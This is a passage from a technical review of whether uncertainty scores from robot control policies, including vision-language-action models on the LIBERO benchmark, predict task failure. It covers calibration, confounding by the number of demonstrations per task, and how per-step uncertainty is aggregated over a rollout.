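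Another test would be to train the controller on a heavy pole and then switch to a light one, which is unfamiliar but physically easier. If uncertainty were high with the light pole, low reward would show that the signal detects failures of learning, while high reward would make it a false alarm. The published pendulum plot covers only one training context.

The reason for the correlation may not matter to someone who only wants a forecast, as long as unfamiliar contexts are also the difficult ones. Otherwise, the forecast will give false alarms in contexts that are new but easy and miss failures in those that are familiar but difficult.

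Cui and colleagues measured the median uncertainty for each driving command in five combinations of town, weather and traffic. Averaged over the five, it was 0.73 for following the road, 0.74 for going straight at an intersection, 0.84 for turning left and 0.89 for turning right. Moving from the training town to the new town raised the average only from 0.79 to 0.82, and new weather raised it by the same amount. The manoeuvre therefore affected uncertainty more than the change of town or weather did. This could mean that the score responds to difficulty, but turns may also have been rarer in the training data. Cui and colleagues recommend a different threshold for each command, because a single one would detect a different share of infractions in turns than on straight roads.

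Grewal and colleagues' results raise the same problem with weather. According to their methods section, they counted false alarms in normal sunny drives, but their results section describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If the negative examples were all sunny, a detector that only recognised bad weather could score highly on the weather tests. SelfOracle, which scores only how unfamiliar the image is, got an *F*₃ of 92% in extreme weather, ahead of the ensembles of 5 and 10. In sunshine with faulty networks, its *F*₃ fell to 57%, while the ensembles stayed above 90%. The sunny test is therefore the better evidence that ensembles detect more than a change in the weather.

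Unfamiliarity and failure often occur together. Keller and colleagues made various changes to the starting observations of a simulated robot arm, then compared how easily their scores detected each change with how much it reduced success. The Spearman correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 for three scores. The harmless image noise mentioned earlier was one of the exceptions.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid the problem by ignoring unfamiliarity altogether. They count a change in conditions only if it raises the expected cost of the task. Their method first trains a policy with a guaranteed upper limit on its average cost in the training conditions, which holds with high probability. It then runs the policy in new conditions and checks whether the cost is too high to be a coincidence.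 If the average cost over *n* attempts exceeds the limit by *τ*, the probability of a result at least this bad in conditions no harder than the training ones is at most

exp(−2*nτ*²)

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up mugs. Each failed grasp had a cost of 1 and each successful one a cost of 0, with a limit of 0.1. If three of four grasps fail in new conditions, the average cost is 0.75 and *τ* is 0.65, so the probability is at most 3.4%. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the method detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm.

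They also compared it with two detectors based on a policy's confidence, using a simulated drone that chooses between recorded manoeuvres to avoid obstacles. All the methods performed similarly when the change made the task harder. When the change did not affect performance, the confidence-based detectors still raised alarms, while Farid and colleagues' method did not. But their method has to measure how well the robot performs over several attempts before it can raise an alarm, so it cannot warn the robot before the first failure.

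## Does it track success for large vision-language-action policies?

The pendulum network learned one task from a short list of numbers. A vision-language-action policy has hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, builds on a model pretrained on images and text, and carries out many tasks from written instructions, so a new context can be a different task or a new wording of the instruction. Researchers can test whether the policy's uncertainty about the opening scene predicts the result before the robot moves.

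Much of this research uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks. The policy receives images from two cameras, the position of the arm and gripper, and an instruction. These tests use four of LIBERO's task suites, each with ten tasks.

| Suite | What distinguishes its tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the object is | Move the bowl that stands between the plate and the ramekin |
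| Object | Which object to move | Put the alphabet soup in the basket |
| Goal | What to do | Open the middle drawer of the cabinet |
| Long | Several steps in a row | Put both the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket |

### Ranking tasks by uncertainty

Römer and colleagues tested whether uncertainty is higher on tasks that a policy performs badly. They used SmolVLA, the larger X-VLA (900 million parameters) and FastWAM (6 billion), which also learns to predict future camera images. They fine-tuned each policy on the 30 tasks of the three shorter suites. After this, the policies never succeeded on the Long tasks, so they added demonstrations of three Long tasks to create differences in skill. They continued training for 15 rounds, each adding five demonstrations of randomly chosen Long tasks.

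In each round, they averaged the uncertainty over the first observations of each task and measured the task's success rate. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two across the ten tasks and reversed its sign, so 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises. The table gives averages over all rounds and three training runs.

| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
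| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| GU | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Action-L2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| ACE | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

Token entropy and perplexity, which apply directly only to SmolVLA, had almost no relation to success (0.10 and −0.04). The scores that best isolate epistemic uncertainty tracked success best, and those that mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty tracked it worst. For FastWAM, the tasks with the widest spread of sampled actions tended to succeed more often.

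DECU is an exception. It compares two policies' velocities, as VFD does, but its correlations were only 0.06 for X-VLA and 0.03 for FastWAM. Its formula may be part of the reason. If *D* is the squared difference between the two velocities, the score is

−ln((1 + e⁻ᴰ)/2)

which cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. It is already 0.686 at *D* = 5, so it barely distinguishes a moderate disagreement from a huge one. *D* is a sum over every movement in an action chunk, so it could easily be that large.

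A correlation of 0.71 across ten tasks means that a task's places in the uncertainty and success rankings typically differ by about two. The typical difference is three for FastWAM's correlation of 0.44 and four for unrelated rankings. With only ten tasks, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in 20. Averaging over rounds only partly reduces the effect of chance, because every round uses the same ten tasks. FastWAM's correlation also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

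Three Long tasks were in the initial training data, so the score might reflect how much data a task had rather than how difficult it is.

In another experiment, Römer and colleagues wrote four rewordings of each Long instruction, each further from the original, and ran the final SmolVLA policy with every version. The last rewording of "Put both moka pots on the stove", for example, was an instruction to move the two pots onto the cooktop. Of the scores they compared, VFD rose most consistently as success fell, although they show this only as curves. The scenes and physical tasks stayed the same, so the score was responding to the policy's trouble with the wording. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered conditions, changes to the instruction cut SmolVLA's success rate from 79% to 6%.

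A score computed from the first observation can miss difficulties that arise later. Römer and colleagues warn that some scenes may "look simple" but still be hard for the policy, for example because the task involves complicated physical contact. Two policies might agree completely on how to reach for a drawer handle even if the drawer then jams when the robot pulls it.

### A probability for each attempt

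Zollo and Zemel went beyond ranking tasks by treating the average probability of a policy's chosen tokens, just before its first action, as the probability that the attempt would succeed. They tested four token-based policies (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on all four suites, and two versions of OpenVLA with lower-precision parameters on three suites each. This makes 22 pairings of policy and suite, each with 500 trials.

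The table gives the success rate and the expected calibration error (ECE) for the full-precision policies.

| Suite | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88%, 0.060 | 94%, 0.046 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.210 |
| Spatial | 83%, 0.088 | 86%, 0.113 | 97%, 0.162 | 89%, 0.099 |
| Goal | 76%, 0.151 | 85%, 0.129 | 96%, 0.116 | 88%, 0.065 |
| Long | 53%, 0.381 | 77%, 0.175 | 93%, 0.134 | 67%, 0.184 |

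OpenVLA and MolmoAct are better calibrated on the suites where they succeed more often. UniVLA and NORA show no clear pattern, and NORA is worst calibrated on the suite where it succeeds most. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the type of token could explain the difference. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token corresponds to one dimension of the action. UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes that a decoder turns into movements, so a token's probability is less directly related to what the arm does.

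The OpenVLA results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that its average confidence hardly changed between suites. Its calibration would then be better on the easier suites mainly because its success rate was closer to that confidence. Its success rate ranged from 53% to 88%, but adding its ECE to its success rate gives between 91% and 94% on every suite. Those sums equal its average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Most of UniVLA's calibration error on Spatial, by contrast, must be underconfidence, because with a success rate of 97%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of its ECE of 0.162.

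Zollo and Zemel tested how much differences in confidence between trials mattered by replacing each trial's confidence with the average for its policy and suite. Part of the link between success and calibration remained, and the Brier scores generally changed little, so the individual confidence values added little to the forecast.

A comparison with another constant forecast supports this. Predicting a suite's actual success rate *p* for every trial gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is lower (better) than the score from the policy's own confidence in all 22 pairings. For OpenVLA, the constant forecast scores 0.249 on Long and 0.106 on Object, while the policy's confidence scores 0.398 and 0.108. The constant forecast has the advantage of using the actual success rate, but it does not distinguish between trials.

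A confidence score could lose this comparison because its overall level is wrong, even if it separates successes from failures well. The published figures allow a rough check, since

Brier score ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) + *g*² − *v*

where *g* is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and success across the bins, and *v* is the variance of the success rate between bins. A score that separates successes from failures has a large *v*. For OpenVLA on Object, the terms are 0.106 + 0.005 − 0.003 = 0.108, so *v* is about 3% of the total variance in outcomes. It is roughly 4% or less in all 22 pairings, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.2 between confidence and success. Before the first action, token probability hardly distinguishes the attempts that will fail, although it becomes more informative during the task.

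### Rephrasing the instruction and rescaling the confidence

Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to improve the confidence values. The first averages them over 20 rephrased instructions for each task. The last column gives the Brier score for always predicting the actual success rate.

| Policy and suite | ECE, original | ECE, averaged | Brier, original | Brier, averaged | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
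| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) fell by up to 40%, but the other policies' ECE changed little. The Brier scores improved much less than the ECE, and only one of the six Brier scores is better than the constant forecast's, by 0.001.

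Zollo and Zemel say the gain comes from averaging out noise from word choice, but that explanation may be incomplete. If OpenVLA was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE was its average confidence minus its success rate, and cancelling noise would not change its average confidence. In that case, the rephrased instructions must have received lower confidence on average than the originals, perhaps because their wording was less familiar.

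The rephrasings also changed OpenVLA's chosen actions. Its first action matched its action under the original wording in all six movement dimensions only 10% of the time on Goal, 13% on Spatial and 43% on Object. The differences were usually small, but much of the averaged confidence is still confidence in actions the robot never carries out.

The second method corrects each action dimension separately. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the calibration error of some dimensions was up to twice that of others, and no dimension was consistently the worst. Ordinary Platt scaling would fit a single curve to the average confidence. The action-wise version fits a curve to each of the *D* dimensions and then averages:

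*c* = (1/*D*) · Σ *σ*(*α*_d · *p*_d + *β*_d)

Here *p*_d is the probability of the chosen token in dimension *d*, *σ* is the S-shaped curve, and *α*_d and *β*_d set its slope and position. Zollo and Zemel fitted *α*_d and *β*_d on 20% of the trials, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The action-wise version consistently had a lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases.

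Unlike a single rising curve, separate curves can also reorder the trials, because they can give more weight to the dimensions that matter most for success. The reported gains are in ECE, however, so they don't show whether the ranking improved. The random splits also put the same ten tasks in both the fitting and test data, and a new task could need different curves.

In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the token scores on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. Before execution, plain token probability had an ECE of 0.212, and the average over rephrasings had an ECE of 0.036. But the averaged version's Brier score was 0.170, hardly better than the 0.173 from always predicting the 77.7% success rate. Huang and colleagues explain that the averaged values lay close together and that Platt scaling then moved them towards the average success rate, which lowers the ECE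 without separating successes from failures. Each averaged estimate also took 713 milliseconds, compared with 65 for plain token probability.

The paper's own method, which measures how well successful demonstrations cover the policy's current internal representation, had an ECE of 0.034 and a Brier score of 0.161. It also works on flow-matching policies, which have no token probabilities. Like the other calibrated scores, it needs some rollouts with known outcomes.

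### Does uncertainty match the quality of the movement?

A robot can complete a task badly, for example by dropping the object twice on the way. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared uncertainty with human judgements of quality. They ran OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0 (a flow-matching policy) on four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator. Of 6,000 runs, 908 succeeded. Two engineers rated each success as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements.

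Four of the eight uncertainty measures come from token probabilities. Three others measure how abruptly the commands to the robot change. The one called action velocity instability averages the size of

*a*ₜ − 2*a*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ₋₂

over the action dimensions, where *a*ₜ is the command at step *t*. It is zero if the command changes at a steady rate and large if the robot jerks back and forth. The last measure runs the policy four times on the same input and computes the spread of its actions.

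The table gives the Spearman correlation between poorer quality and two of the measures. It leaves out OpenVLA's results on the last two tasks, where the model had only nine and six successes.

| Task | Policy | Token entropy | Action velocity instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | OpenVLA | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Pick up an object | π0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Pick up an object | SpatialVLA | 0.60 | 0.61 |
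| Move one object near another | OpenVLA | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Move one object near another | π0 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Move one object near another | SpatialVLA | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Put one object in another | π0 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Put one object in another | SpatialVLA | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Put one object on another | π0 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Put one object on another | SpatialVLA | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Valle and colleagues recommend velocity instability and a similar measure of changes in acceleration. They describe the agreement as moderate or strong in eight of the 12 combinations of task and policy. But by their own thresholds, their published coefficients show moderate or strong agreement in seven combinations for these two measures and eight for token entropy, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either type of measure.

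The instability measures compare successive commands, not the possible actions for one input, so they are also not predictive uncertainty in the usual sense. The engineers' criteria included hesitation and smoothness, so some agreement between jerky commands and low ratings was almost inevitable.

In the "move near" task, the engineers gave a low rating if the object ended up in the wrong orientation, such as a bottle that had fallen over. This weakened the correlations, because a policy can move smoothly and still knock over a bottle. Excluding those runs raised the correlation for velocity instability from 0.13 to 0.66 for π0 and from 0.29 to 0.58 for SpatialVLA.

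Repeating the calculation four times was the least useful approach. In six of the 12 combinations, the policy returned identical actions each time, so the measured spread was zero, as it would be for any policy that always chooses the most probable token. The repetitions also took about three to four times as long as generating the action.

Valle and colleagues also compared successful runs with failed ones, and their effect sizes convert directly into AUROC values. When π0 picked up objects, the token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.92 for separating failures from high-quality successes, but only 0.67 for separating them from low-quality successes. For SpatialVLA, the values were 0.89 and 0.52. When π0 put one object on another, the AUROC for high-quality successes was 0.20, so these successes usually had higher uncertainty than the failures.

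In some failures, the robot never moved, perhaps because the policy had not located the object. These runs looked very certain because constant commands have no instability. Valle and colleagues suggest also checking for a minimum amount of movement. All these scores are averages over a complete run, so even the strong results are not predictions made before the run starts.

### From tasks to single attempts

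The experiments measure different things, so a good result in one does not predict a good result in another.

| Test | What it compares | When the score is available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | A task's average uncertainty with its success rate | Before the robot moves | Moderate to strong ranking of ten tasks |
| Zollo and Zemel | A stated probability with the outcome of one attempt | Before the robot moves | Calibration varies, and confidence barely separates successes from failures |
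| Valle and colleagues | Average uncertainty with experts' ratings of successful runs | After the run | Agreement ranges from none to strong |

The first two results may differ for several reasons. VFD measures disagreement between policies, while token probability mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty within a single policy. Averaging over many starting scenes also removes noise that remains in a score for a single attempt. Finally, the range of success rates matters. Römer and colleagues deliberately created large differences in skill between tasks, while Zollo and Zemel used policies that other researchers had already fine-tuned for each suite.

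To see the effect of that range, suppose a score ranks ten tasks perfectly but gives every attempt at the same task the same value. If the tasks' success rates are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the AUROC for single attempts is 0.83. If they are 76%, 78% and so on up to 94%, the AUROC is only 0.63, although the correlation across tasks is perfect in both cases. Among attempts at any one task, the AUROC is 0.5 because they all have the same score.

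Such a score could show where more demonstrations are needed, as with the pendulum's pole weights. To test whether uncertainty also predicts whether a single attempt will succeed, researchers would have to run many attempts at the same task from different starting scenes and compare each scene's uncertainty with its outcomes.

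## Does the score measure difficulty, or only how much training data a task had?

Römer and colleagues interpret a task's average uncertainty as a sign of "how difficult the respective task is for that policy". A task can be difficult for a policy because it requires precise movements or because the training data contain few examples of it. Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolVLA and examined which of these a score must detect to do well.

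They compared the earlier scores with their own KV-CTX and KV-DEC, which use a single policy and measure training coverage. To save computation, they scored the policies at only two points, before adding new demonstrations and after ten rounds of adding them at random. The table gives the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and success across the ten Long tasks, with the sign reversed as before.

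| Score | Average | Before new data | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| GU | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| ACE | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.94 | about 0.70 |

VFD's average of 0.75 is close to the original 0.71, so the repetition succeeded. But the last row is not an uncertainty score at all. It is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of demonstrations of the task in the training data. Computing it requires no images and no network, yet on average it ranks the tasks at least as well as every learned score. (The value of 0.70 follows from the other two numbers in the row.)

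The experiment's design explains most of this. Keller and colleagues kept the original starting data, which include demonstrations of only three Long tasks. At the start, the policy succeeds in 70–88% of attempts at these three and almost always fails the other seven.

A score can do well just by separating these two groups. If it gave one value to the three tasks with demonstrations and a higher value to the other seven, its correlation would be 0.80 if all ten success rates differed, and ties among the failing tasks would push it higher. VFD's correlation of 0.83 is hardly better than that.

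The same split makes the kernel heads look better than they are when the measure is Pearson correlation. Before the new data, KV-CTX reached 0.94 and VFD reached 0.75. KV-CTX gives low values to the three tasks with demonstrations and much higher values to the other seven, which matches the pattern of success almost perfectly, but the demonstration count alone reached 0.997.

After ten rounds, every task has some demonstrations and the correlations are lower. VFD still has a correlation of 0.82 with the number of demonstrations, which in turn has a correlation of 0.70 with success. If VFD were related to success only through that number, its correlation with success would be roughly 0.82 × 0.70 = 0.57. The actual value is 0.66, but with ten tasks and three training runs the difference could easily be chance. For ACE, the same calculation gives 0.21 × 0.70 = 0.15, which is the value Keller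 and colleagues measured.

ACE is an odd case because it mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. Before the new data was added, the sampled actions happened to spread more widely on the tasks without demonstrations, which gave ACE a correlation of 0.72 with success. Most of that correlation disappeared once every task had some data.

Even so, the correlation is not spurious, because a lack of demonstrations causes failure, and a score that detects the lack will predict the failure. But the experiment can't show that uncertainty identifies tasks that are hard for some other reason. A direct test would give every task the same number of demonstrations and check whether tasks with higher uncertainty still had lower success rates.

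### Which starting situations will fail?

The demonstration count has one value per task, so it can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. Keller and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty scores can by running each policy three times from each of LIBERO's 50 standard starting situations for every Long task. They computed the AUROC for each task that had both successes and failures, then averaged the results.

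| Score | Within-task AUROC after ten rounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.61 | 0.56–0.66 |
| KV-CTX | 0.57 | 0.50–0.63 |
| VFD | 0.55 | 0.51–0.60 |
| GU | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 |

The scores that mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty were close to 0.5 or below it.

VFD and the kernel heads also rank situations differently within a task. Before the new data, the rank correlation between VFD and KV-CTX was 0.81 with all tasks pooled, but only 0.25–0.27 within tasks. If both closely tracked the risk of failure, the within-task correlation would be higher. VFD and GU are much more strongly correlated within tasks (0.74–0.78), but they compare the same two policies, so anything peculiar to that pair affects both scores.

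A second test produced the same pattern. Keller and colleagues trained a stronger policy, the "supervisor", on demonstrations of all 40 tasks. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with 24% for the original policy before the new data and about 50% after ten rounds. They then handed the most uncertain situations to the supervisor and measured the combined success rate for every possible share handed over. A result of 0 means this was no better than handing over situations at random, and 1 means it was as good as using an ideal ranking made with knowledge of the outcomes.

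Across all tasks, the demonstration count scored 0.52, against 0.51 for KV-DEC, 0.50 for KV-CTX and 0.48 for VFD. Using the count would also have let the original policy handle the most situations (32%, against 30% for KV-DEC and 21% for VFD) while keeping combined success within two percentage points of the supervisor's. Within tasks, where the count is useless, the values after ten rounds were 0.11 for KV-DEC, 0.07 for VFD and 0.05 for KV-CTX. Only KV-DEC's interval excluded zero.

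### How much of the outcome is chance?

Weak results within tasks could mean that the scores are poor, or that there is little to predict. Because Keller and colleagues repeated each starting situation, they could estimate how much of the variation in outcomes is predictable. If *p* is the probability of success from one situation, the total variance of the outcomes is

variance between tasks + variance of *p* within tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

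The last term is chance. SmolVLA generates each action from random numbers, so the same scene can lead to different movements and results. This term is zero for a situation that always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half.

For example, suppose one task has two starting situations with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has two with 0.5 and 0.1. Overall success is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. The difference between the tasks accounts for 0.04 of this, the differences between situations within each task for another 0.04, and chance for the remaining 0.17. Even someone who knew all four probabilities could not predict most of the variation.

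Three runs per situation give only a rough estimate of *p*. Identical situations would seem to differ slightly just through luck, and Keller and colleagues corrected for this. Their estimates were:

| Source of variation | Before new data | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Between starting situations of the same task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Between repeats of the same situation | about 20% | 44% |

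The first column shows why the task-level test looked so good at the start. Most of the variation was between tasks, and the number of demonstrations accounts for nearly all of that variation.

The 44% limits any forecast made before the robot moves, because such a forecast has one value for each starting situation and can't account for differences between repeats of that situation. The limit is tighter within a task, because differences between tasks no longer help. Only 20–25 of the remaining 64–69 percentage points are then predictable, or about a third.

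This limit can be translated into an AUROC. Suppose a score equals the true probability of failure in every situation. Let *m* be the average of these probabilities, and Δ the average gap between two situations picked at random. The AUROC is then

0.5 + Δ / (4*m*(1 − *m*))

If every situation has a 50% chance of failure, Δ is zero and the perfect score has an AUROC of 0.5. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Δ is 1/3, *m* is 1/2 and the AUROC is 0.83. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, found the same ceiling in simulations of medical risk scores that were exactly right. A perfect score reached an AUROC of only 0.67 when the risks had a bell-shaped distribution around 50%, and 0.58 when the same distribution was squeezed into the range from 25% to 75%.

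An even spread from 0 to 1 also makes a third of the variance predictable, the same share as in the robot data after ten rounds. A perfect advance score might therefore have had a within-task AUROC of about 0.8 on that data. This figure is rough because the variance shares are averages over tasks that may differ a lot. It suggests that chance explains why no score had an AUROC near 1, but the best reached only 0.61, so the scores probably also missed much of the predictable variance.

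To gauge the effect of chance, Keller and colleagues ranked the situations by how much better the supervisor did than the original policy in a single run of each, then tested this ranking on the other two runs. It scored 0.27 within tasks on the scale from 0 to 1, so even one actual result from each policy is a weak guide to the next result from the same situation. KV-DEC's 0.11 is about 40% of that value, and VFD's 0.07 is about a quarter.

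The within-task test is hard on LIBERO because the benchmark's standard starting situations contain few large differences for an uncertainty score to detect. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on and moves the objects so little that the change is almost invisible. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues moved the target object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero.

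### Changing the inputs on purpose

Keller and colleagues therefore created larger differences. They trained new policies on all 379 demonstrations of the ten Long tasks, so that no task lacked data, and then altered what the policies received. The 12 alterations, which included dimmer light, a partly hidden target, a blacked-out wrist camera and a reworded instruction, did not change which actions were correct. The policies ran three times from each of ten starting situations per task, with and without each alteration. They succeeded in 79% of the unaltered attempts and 58% of the altered ones.

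The within-task AUROC for failure was now much higher, at 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD. A demonstration count would have scored 0.5, because an altered scene still belongs to the same task and so has the same count. The uncertainty scores therefore contain information that the count does not.

Some of the improvement comes from the fact that some alterations hurt the policy much more than others. The policy never succeeded with the wrist camera blacked out. It succeeded 13% of the time with a strongly reworded instruction and 27% with synonyms for all the objects, while faint image noise did no harm. A score that gave every attempt with a blacked-out camera the same high value would rank many certain failures correctly without distinguishing one starting scene from another. The test is therefore good evidence that uncertainty can identify harmful kinds of change, but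 much weaker evidence that it can distinguish between two scenes with no obvious problem.

The supervisor in this experiment had trained on the same kinds of alteration. Handing over the most uncertain situations within each task scored 0.46 for KV-DEC and 0.40 for both KV-CTX and VFD, far above the earlier values. Ranking by a single run of each policy scored 0.21.

But the benefit depended on what the supervisor could do, and a high uncertainty score cannot indicate whether the supervisor will do better than the policy it replaces. Handing over raised success from 0% to 50% with the blacked-out camera, and from 13% to 58% with the strongly reworded instruction. When Keller and colleagues moved the other camera, both policies' performance fell about equally, so handing over did not help. With the target partly hidden, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy.

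### Detected changes and harmful changes

Keller and colleagues also tested how well the scores detect an alteration, whether or not it causes a failure. The AUROC here is the chance that an altered starting observation scores higher than an unaltered one from the same task.

| Alteration | KV-CTX | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
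| Instruction from another task, objects absent | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| One typing error in the instruction | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Light at 40% of normal | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Target moved by 10 cm | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Another object moved next to the target | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Mild image noise | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Reported arm position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The link between detection and harm had large exceptions in both directions. Some scene changes that KV-DEC detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points, more than some changes that it detected almost perfectly. An alarm threshold low enough to catch the moderately detected changes would also trigger alarms for less harmful ones.

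The scores barely detected the 3 cm error in the arm's reported position, probably because the position and gripper readings supply only 8 of the 2,888 numbers that go into KV-CTX, so a small change in them hardly affects the overall distance from the training data. A smaller kernel head that uses only those readings detected the error every time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a general form of this problem. The best way to measure distance depends on which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, and the designer has only familiar ones to work with.

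Specialised heads have the opposite weakness. When the robot received an instruction from another task whose objects were not in the scene, the instruction and the images were each familiar, and every head that used only one of them scored 0.50. KV-DEC, which uses the combined representation, detected the mismatch perfectly.

Keller and colleagues also introduced changes 100 steps into a rollout and compared the next 50 steps with an unaltered run. When they put "do not" in front of the instruction, KV-CTX detected the change with an AUROC of 0.83, while VFD reached only 0.63. The two policies' actions largely matched even though the instruction now meant the opposite.

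Image classifiers also encounter unfamiliar but harmless inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs by a factor of 2, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. It isn't obvious whether the brightened images should count as unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected all of them would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier also got 6% of the original photographs wrong, and a monitor that accepted every familiar image would miss those errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should test monitors directly on the model's errors, which they can do wherever they have labelled data.

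For robots, the harm varies even more with the kind of change. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93% of the time with a changed background and 89% with changed lighting, but 56% with a changed camera position and 32% when the arm started in a different pose. A monitor that reacted equally to all four would give mostly false alarms when the background changed.

### Is recognising coverage enough?

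Keller and colleagues think the scores can still be useful. Counting demonstrations requires sorting the training data into tasks and knowing which task the robot is facing. In a kitchen the robot has never seen, or with an instruction nobody anticipated, there is no count, but an uncertainty score can still be computed. To help decide which tasks need more demonstrations, the score has to detect poor coverage. The researchers consider ranking the tasks well necessary for that purpose, but a weak test of a score.

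Römer and colleagues' experiment with reworded instructions supports this defence. Every version had the same number of demonstrations, so that number can't explain why VFD rose as success fell.

Keller and colleagues recommend that researchers running future tests report a simple measure of coverage, such as the number of demonstrations, beside every uncertainty score. They also recommend reporting results across tasks separately from results within tasks, repeating runs from each starting situation, and testing variations known to affect success, such as those in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus.

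Those benchmarks do not automatically provide the repeated runs. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports one attempt at each of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, and acknowledges that this cannot measure how stable each variant's result is. A policy that fails one attempt might succeed on the next four. Three attempts at every variant would take over 30,000 rollouts, so running fewer variants more times each may be a better use of computing time for testing uncertainty.

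The evidence behind these recommendations comes from one policy, SmolVLA, in one simulator, with ten tasks and three training runs. X-VLA and FastWAM started from the same uneven mix of demonstrations in the original experiment, so the demonstration count would probably do well for them too, but Keller and colleagues did not test them. They chose the alterations, and a different selection could strengthen or weaken the link between detection and harm. They designed KV-CTX and KV-DEC through informal trials, which may favour these scores in the comparison with VFD. Such choices are less likely to explain the demonstration-count result, since it undercuts the task-level success of their own scores as much as VFD's.

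## At what point in a task is the signal informative?

A policy's uncertainty changes at every step, but a rollout has only one outcome. Comparing the two requires choosing which steps to use and how to combine them, and that choice can reverse the result.

The table compares several ways to score two invented rollouts of 200 steps each. The first rollout fails. Its uncertainty is 0.9 for ten consecutive steps, when the gripper fumbles the object, and 0.1 otherwise. The second succeeds, and its uncertainty is 0.2 except for one noisy step at 1.0. A *windowed maximum* averages the uncertainty over every stretch of a given length and keeps the highest average.

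| Score for the rollout | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all steps | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Highest single step | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Windowed maximum, 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Windowed maximum, 50 steps | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Windowed maximum, 100 steps | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Mean uncertainty makes the successful run look riskier than the failed one, because 190 low-uncertainty steps dilute the failed run's spike. The single highest step also ranks the runs incorrectly, because it depends on one noisy value. A ten-step window ranks them correctly, but a window of more than 72 steps dilutes the spike again.

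### Short spikes and long averages

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call the dilution the "Averaging Trap". They tested several alternatives to the mean on OpenVLA. At each step, they computed the entropy of the token probabilities in each of the seven action dimensions. Their method combines these values with a windowed maximum and two sets of weights:

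- **Motion.** If the command in a dimension has changed sign since the last step, its entropy counts *α* times, and otherwise 1 − *α* times. With *α* = 0.9, uncertainty during a reversal counts nine times as much as uncertainty during steady movement.
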